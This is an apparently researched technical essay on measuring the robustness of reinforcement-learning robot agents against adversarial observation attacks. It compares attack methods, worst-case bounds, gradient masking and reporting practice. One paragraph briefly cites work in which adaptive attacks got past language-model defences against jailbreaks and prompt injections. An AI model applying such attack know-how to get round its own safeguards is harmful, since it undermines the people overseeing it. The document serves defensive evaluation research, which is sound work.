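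$$G^* = \min_{\alpha\in\mathcal A} G(\alpha) \le G(\hat\alpha).$$

Suppose a robot scores 3,000 points without an attack and 1,200 against one attacker. Its worst-case score is then at most 1,200, however the attacker was trained. If a second attacker only lowers the score to 2,900, the worst case could still be 1,200 or lower. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that the robot is robust, because the search may have missed a weakness.

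The bound is estimated from a limited number of test episodes, so it can be slightly wrong, and searching over more attackers makes the error larger. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, trained 100 attackers for each type of learned attack and reported the lowest score, averaged over 50 episodes. If all 100 were equally strong and the return varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 500, each average would have a standard error of about 71, and the lowest would typically be about 180 points too low. Testing the chosen attacker again on new episodes removes this bias.

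No attack can supply a lower bound, meaning a return that the victim is certain to reach. That takes a calculation over every allowed perturbation. WocaR, the defence that Liang and colleagues propose, builds a calculation of this kind into training. It first finds a range that contains every action the victim could take if its input changed by at most $\varepsilon$. A second critic then assumes that the attacker always gets the worst action in that range:

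$$\underline Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \min_{\hat a\in\hat{\mathcal A}(s')} \underline Q(s',\hat a).$$

The range $\hat{\mathcal A}(s')$ may include actions that no perturbation can produce, so an exact solution would be a lower bound. In practice a neural network approximates the solution, so the result is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that their attack offers no formal guarantees either, but argue that methods with such guarantees were practical only in simple environments.

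### What the attacker's knowledge can change

A victim playing rock-paper-scissors might pick rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A strict attacker needs some practice games to notice this, after which it always plays paper and wins half of its games. An attacker that knows the probabilities beforehand can play paper from the first game, but it still wins only half. An attacker wins every game if it can see each of the victim's choices before making its own.

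The same distinction applies to trained attackers. SA-RL trains an attacker to follow a rule that turns the current state into a perturbation. Access to the victim's rewards or parameters can help the attacker find a good rule sooner, but it doesn't add any rules to the set being searched, so $G^*$ doesn't change. Information that the attacker reads during the attack lets it follow rules that were impossible before, so it can lower $G^*$ as well as speed up the search.

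Reading a victim's internals does not always lower its worst-case performance. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that, against a fixed victim without memory, an attacker that sees the full state needs only the current state to mount the strongest possible attack. The victim's activations depend only on that state, so reading them adds nothing in principle. The attackers with access to activations in Casper and colleagues' football experiment therefore probably just learned faster, although the black-box control had not caught up after 50 million steps. Reading the internals can lower the worst case if the victim has a hidden memory, if the attacker sees only part of the state, or if the attacker can see the victim's sampled action before choosing its own.

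Withholding the training reward also means that the attacker minimises the victim's success instead, so it may never reach the lowest return, however long it trains. The strict attacks in Zheng and colleagues' experiments never lowered an undefended Ant robot's average reward below 188, while a white-box attack in Liang and colleagues' tests reached −2580. The figure of 188 is therefore a valid but very loose upper bound on the worst-case return. A bound on the success rate does not have this problem, because the attacker minimises success directly.

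### Five defended robots

Besides ordinary agents, Zheng and colleagues attacked robots that had gone through five kinds of robust training:

- SA penalises an agent when a small change in its input would change its action a lot.
- ATLA trains the agent and an attacker in turns, as Zhang and colleagues proposed.
- ATLA-SA combines the first two methods and gives the agent a memory.
- RADIAL trains the agent on an upper limit for the loss that a bounded perturbation could cause.
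- WocaR adds the worst-case critic.

These tasks have a dense training reward, which the attackers do not receive. SA-RL and all four versions of IMAP learn from the surrogate reward but are scored by the victims' average episode reward. The table gives the results for the one-legged Hopper, where a perturbation could change each input by up to 0.075.

| Defence | No attack | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence | Lowest |
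|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 3616 | 1850 | 2140 | 1646 | 2917 | 1832 | 1646 |
| SA | 3705 | 1826 | 1282 | 1346 | 1714 | 2278 | 1282 |
| RADIAL | 3740 | 1622 | 2194 | 1647 | 1871 | 1895 | 1622 |
| ATLA-SA | 3291 | 1585 | 1685 | 1536 | 1807 | 1823 | 1536 |
| ATLA | 2559 | 875 | 689 | 639 | 672 | 808 | 639 |

The rows rank the agents by their robustness to SA-RL alone, with the most robust at the top. If the tester ranks them by the lowest score in each row instead, the SA agent's score falls from 1826 to 1282, and it drops from second place to fourth, behind RADIAL and ATLA-SA. A tester who ran only the divergence version would have ranked the SA agent first.

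The SA agent's fall is too large to be explained by chance in the test episodes. Each score is an average over 300 episodes, and the agent's 254-point gap with ATLA-SA is now about 11 times the standard error of the difference. The 24-point gap between WocaR and RADIAL in the last column is within one standard error, so it is unclear which of the two ranks first.

The best attack also depended on the victim, and the victim's training method did not predict it. The ATLA-SA agent was most vulnerable to the policy-coverage attack in Walker but to the risk attack in Ant. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one kind of agent often worked poorly against another, so an agent could look robust only because nobody had tuned an attack for it. They trained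 2,328 attackers per agent, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

The table ranks five trained agents, but the defences themselves might rank differently because robust training can turn out well or badly by luck. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setup, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness, and Liang and colleagues picked middling agents out of 30. A fair comparison of defences would attack several agents trained with each one.

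### How much exploration added

Zheng and colleagues highlight their results against WocaR, the newest of the five defences. They report that IMAP reduced the agents' reward by 54.6% in Hopper (their table of scores gives 54.5%), 34.1% in Walker and 38.1% in HalfCheetah. These percentages compare IMAP with no attack, and SA-RL alone caused most of the reduction.

| Robot with WocaR | SA-RL | IMAP, policy coverage only | IMAP, best of four versions |
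|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 48.8% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Walker | 30.9% | 30.8% | 34.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 29.4% | 33.3% | 38.1% |

The best version of IMAP therefore adds about 6, 3 and 9 points. Returns varied greatly between episodes. In Walker, they averaged 2,871 under SA-RL and 2,740 under IMAP, with standard deviations above 1,100. That gap is 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The gaps in the other two robots are larger than sampling error. However, these calculations cover only the test episodes, and a second training run of either attack might have given a different average.

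In the dense-reward tests, as in the sparse-reward ones, comparing the best of four IMAP attacks with SA-RL alone favours IMAP. If all five attacks were equally good and luck alone decided their order, one of the four IMAP versions would produce the lowest score 80% of the time. Across the 22 agents, IMAP's best version beat SA-RL 15 times, lost 4 times and tied 3 times. Excluding ties, it won 79% of the comparisons, almost exactly what luck would produce.

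A fairer comparison uses policy coverage alone, which beat SA-RL on 13 agents, lost on 7 and tied on 2. Its average scores were about 12% lower in Hopper and Walker, but less than 2% lower in HalfCheetah and Ant. Exploration probably helps in these tasks, though much less than in the sparse-reward tasks where the victim hardly ever failed under SA-RL.

### The missing control

Because SA-RL received the same surrogate reward as IMAP in these tests, the comparison measures the value of better exploration, not how much an attacker loses without access to the training reward. Measuring that loss would require running one algorithm against the same victims, once with each reward.

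The closest figures come from two papers. Liang and colleagues attacked what appear to be the same agents with SA-RL, which used the training reward, and with PA-AD, a white-box attack from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). In PA-AD, a learned "director" chooses the direction in which to push the victim's policy, and an "actor" uses the victim's network to compute a perturbation that pushes it that way. The table compares these results with the strict ones. Lower scores mean stronger attacks.

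| Robot and defence | SA-RL, training reward | SA-RL, surrogate reward | Lowest of the five strict attacks | PA-AD, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, SA | 1076 | 1826 | 1282 | 856 |
| Hopper, ATLA-SA | 1772 | 1585 | 1536 | 1232 |
| Hopper, RADIAL | 1722 | 1622 | 1622 | 1439 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 2390 | 1850 | 1646 | 2579 |
| Walker, SA | 2908 | 3927 | 3072 | 1042 |
| Walker, ATLA-SA | 3663 | 3508 | 2868 | 1224 |
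| Walker, RADIAL | 3320 | 4376 | 4376 | 1395 |
| Walker, WocaR | 3770 | 2871 | 2740 | 2722 |
| HalfCheetah, SA | 3028 | 2997 | 2984 | 2512 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA-SA | 5058 | 4170 | 4170 | 2576 |
| HalfCheetah, RADIAL | 3253 | 1654 | 1641 | 2674 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR | 5365 | 4257 | 3734 | 4269 |
| Ant, SA | 2511 | 2698 | 2643 | −1296 |
| Ant, ATLA-SA | 3765 | 3125 | 2611 | 220 |

SA-RL did more damage with the surrogate reward in 10 of the 14 rows, even though Liang and colleagues reported the best of 100 attackers. An attacker is unlikely to be generally better at lowering a reward it cannot see, so differences in tuning or scoring between the two teams could explain the pattern, as with the undefended robots.

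The teams may not have attacked the same networks. Most of the scores without an attack and under random noise match to the last digit, including their spreads, although Liang and colleagues averaged 50 episodes and Zheng and colleagues 300. The later team probably reused the earlier team's numbers, so the match is weak evidence that the agents are identical.

A simple control would train SA-RL and IMAP with each of the two rewards. All four combinations would get the same victims, training steps, tuning effort and number of random seeds, and each attacker would be scored on both the victim's return and its success rate. The difference between the two rewards within one algorithm would measure the value of the withheld information. The results would also show whether exploration still helps once the attacker gets feedback at every step. The dense-reward robots would suit this control best,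 because in a task that rewards the victim only for reaching a goal, the training reward and the surrogate are nearly the same.

### Three win rates from one game

The reported figures for You Shall Not Pass are 86% for the best of five runs of the original attack by Gleave and colleagues, 59.64% for the re-run by Zheng and colleagues, and 83.91% for IMAP.

If results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the original attack's true average were 59.64%, its training runs would need a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points for the best of five to reach 86%. With that much variation, a gap of 24 points between one run of the original attack and one run of IMAP would not be surprising. If the runs vary much less, the two teams must have trained or tested the attack differently, and their figures can't be compared directly.

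Comparing two attack algorithms requires averaging several runs of each under the same conditions. A tester judging the runner's robustness can instead use the strongest attacker anyone has found, however many attempts it took. By that standard, the original experiment shows that the runner's worst-case win rate is about 14% or lower. IMAP and the later attack with a reward written by GPT-4o came close but did not lower that bound.

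### The case for a fully informed tester

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to machine learning, recommending that testers assume the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. A defence that withstands every attacker with full access also withstands those who know less, but the reverse does not follow. On this view, hiding the victim's rewards and parameters from the attacker during testing only makes the victim look safer than it is.

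Carlini and colleagues allow defenders to keep secrets that are easy to replace if they leak and that an attacker cannot extract by querying the system. The information on the strict list meets neither condition well. Replacing a leaked policy network means training a new one, which may have the same weakness. Attackers have built working copies of a policy from its observations and actions, and have estimated value functions from visible rewards. A complicated training reward is harder to reconstruct, but changing it means retraining the agent.

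The RADIAL agent in Walker supports the objection most clearly. None of the five strict attacks got its reward below 4376, compared with 5251 without an attack, which made it look like the most robust Walker agent by more than 1,300 points. In Liang and colleagues' test, PA-AD brought its reward down to 1395. If both tests used the same agent and it has no memory, a strict attacker could in principle learn the same perturbations, since they depend only on the state. The agent's worst-case reward under the strict threat model would then also be at most 1395, and it would have scored 4376 only because the five attacks failed to find stronger perturbations.

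Defences in other fields have also been tested too weakly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied the papers and source code of thirteen published defences and developed new attacks for them. They argue that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong attack designed for that particular defence, though they do not conclude that the underlying ideas are worthless. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which deals with attacks that hide instructions in material a language model reads, finds that many academic tests use attacks that ignore the defence, whereas a resourceful attacker would optimise against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with stronger attacks that adapted to them.

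An attacker can know which defence a victim uses without knowing the victim's parameters. It could, for example, read a paper on WocaR and design its exploration accordingly. Zheng and colleagues' attacker does not know how the victim was trained, so their tests leave out this middle case. Trying all four exploration terms and keeping the best is a limited form of adaptation, because the attacker responds to what works without knowing why.

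### What strict attacks can still add

A successful white-box attack proves that a weakness exists, but an outsider might never find it. A successful strict black-box attack also shows that someone without access to the victim's internals can find the weakness within the number of games the attack used. This helps a developer decide what to fix first, though it matters less if the attack also needed access that few outsiders have, such as control of a robot's sensor readings.

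Attacks that do not use gradients can also expose a defence that merely hides the victim's gradients, a problem called gradient masking. For example, a victim might round every input to the nearest tenth. Both 0.34 and 0.341 become 0.3, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. But raising the input from 0.34 to 0.36 makes it round to 0.4, which may change the victim's action. An attacker that learns from the results of its games can discover this without calculating a gradient.

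For this reason Carlini and colleagues recommend checking with at least one gradient-free attack. Such an attack should nearly always do worse than a gradient-based attack on the same model, and they treat the opposite result as strong evidence of gradient masking. A transfer attack serves a similar purpose because it gets its gradients from a surrogate network.

Some of the robot results need this check. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a Hopper agent trained against PA-AD kept a reward of 2521 under PA-AD but only 1529 under SA-RL, which cannot read the network. Testing with PA-AD alone would have greatly overstated this agent's robustness. Testing with the same attack used in training is a known mistake, since an agent can learn to resist that specific attack. The strict attacks also beat PA-AD against WocaR in Hopper and HalfCheetah and against RADIAL in HalfCheetah, though those comparisons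 combine results from two papers. Masking is one possible cause, but PA-AD's director also learns by trial and error and may have settled on a mediocre strategy.

Strict attacks can also miss weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that models with built-in randomness defeated most gradient-free attacks then available. A strict adversarial policy may also never encounter a case where the victim fails. It is therefore useful alongside a white-box attack, because the two fail for different reasons, but it is a poor substitute for one when the developer has access to the network.

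### What an evaluation should report

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) describe research on attacks against reinforcement learning agents as badly fragmented. Studies differ in their attack settings, perturbation limits and measures of damage, so their claims are hard to reproduce or compare. Their software library runs combinations of attacks and defences over several perturbation limits and random seeds. It reports the average return, the worst episodes and the loss of performance as the limit grows.

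The standard software library's three built-in attacks all use the victim's gradients. They alter each observation before the defence processes it, apparently without taking the defence into account. In tests on a lunar lander and a highway driving task, averaging recent observations was consistently among the better defences, while some other common defences did more harm than the attacks. The result for averaging may not hold against an attacker that knows about it and keeps pushing the observations in one direction.

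An evaluation that others can interpret and build on would report:

- what the attacker knew while training and what it read during the attack, with the source of its reward signal
- whether it controlled an opponent or changed observations, and how large the changes could be
- the number of steps or queries, including those spent on tuning and on discarded attackers
- the victim's return and its success rate, both with and without the attack
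- the number of attackers trained, the average and spread of their results, and the strongest one's score on fresh episodes
- results for random noise or an untrained opponent, for an undefended victim, and for a white-box attack where the tester has access
- the trained victims and the code, so that others can look for a stronger attack

Running the attack on the undefended victim shows whether it works at all. Carlini and colleagues suggest two further checks when an attack fails: doubling the length of the search to see whether the attack is still improving, and raising the perturbation limit until the attack succeeds. An attack that cannot defeat the victim even with very large perturbations probably has a fault.

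When a tester has several attacks, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend choosing the best one for each input instead of the best one overall. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to choose an attacker for each starting state $s_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\min_i G(\alpha_i, s_0)\Big] \le \min_i\, \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[G(\alpha_i, s_0)\big].$$

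The left side is a tighter bound, and a real attacker could achieve it by choosing a policy based on the starting state. But the tester has to average several episodes from each start before choosing, because picking the worst single episode would mistake the victim's bad luck for the attacker's skill.

In published results, the WocaR agent in Hopper has an average reward of 3616 without an attack. The strongest of five strict black-box attackers lowered this to about 1646 with perturbations of up to 0.075, so the agent's worst-case average reward under perturbations of that size is at most about 1646. Another team's white-box attack lowered the reward only to 2579 on what appears to be the same agent. The white-box attacker should have had the advantage, so the next step would be to find out why it did worse.
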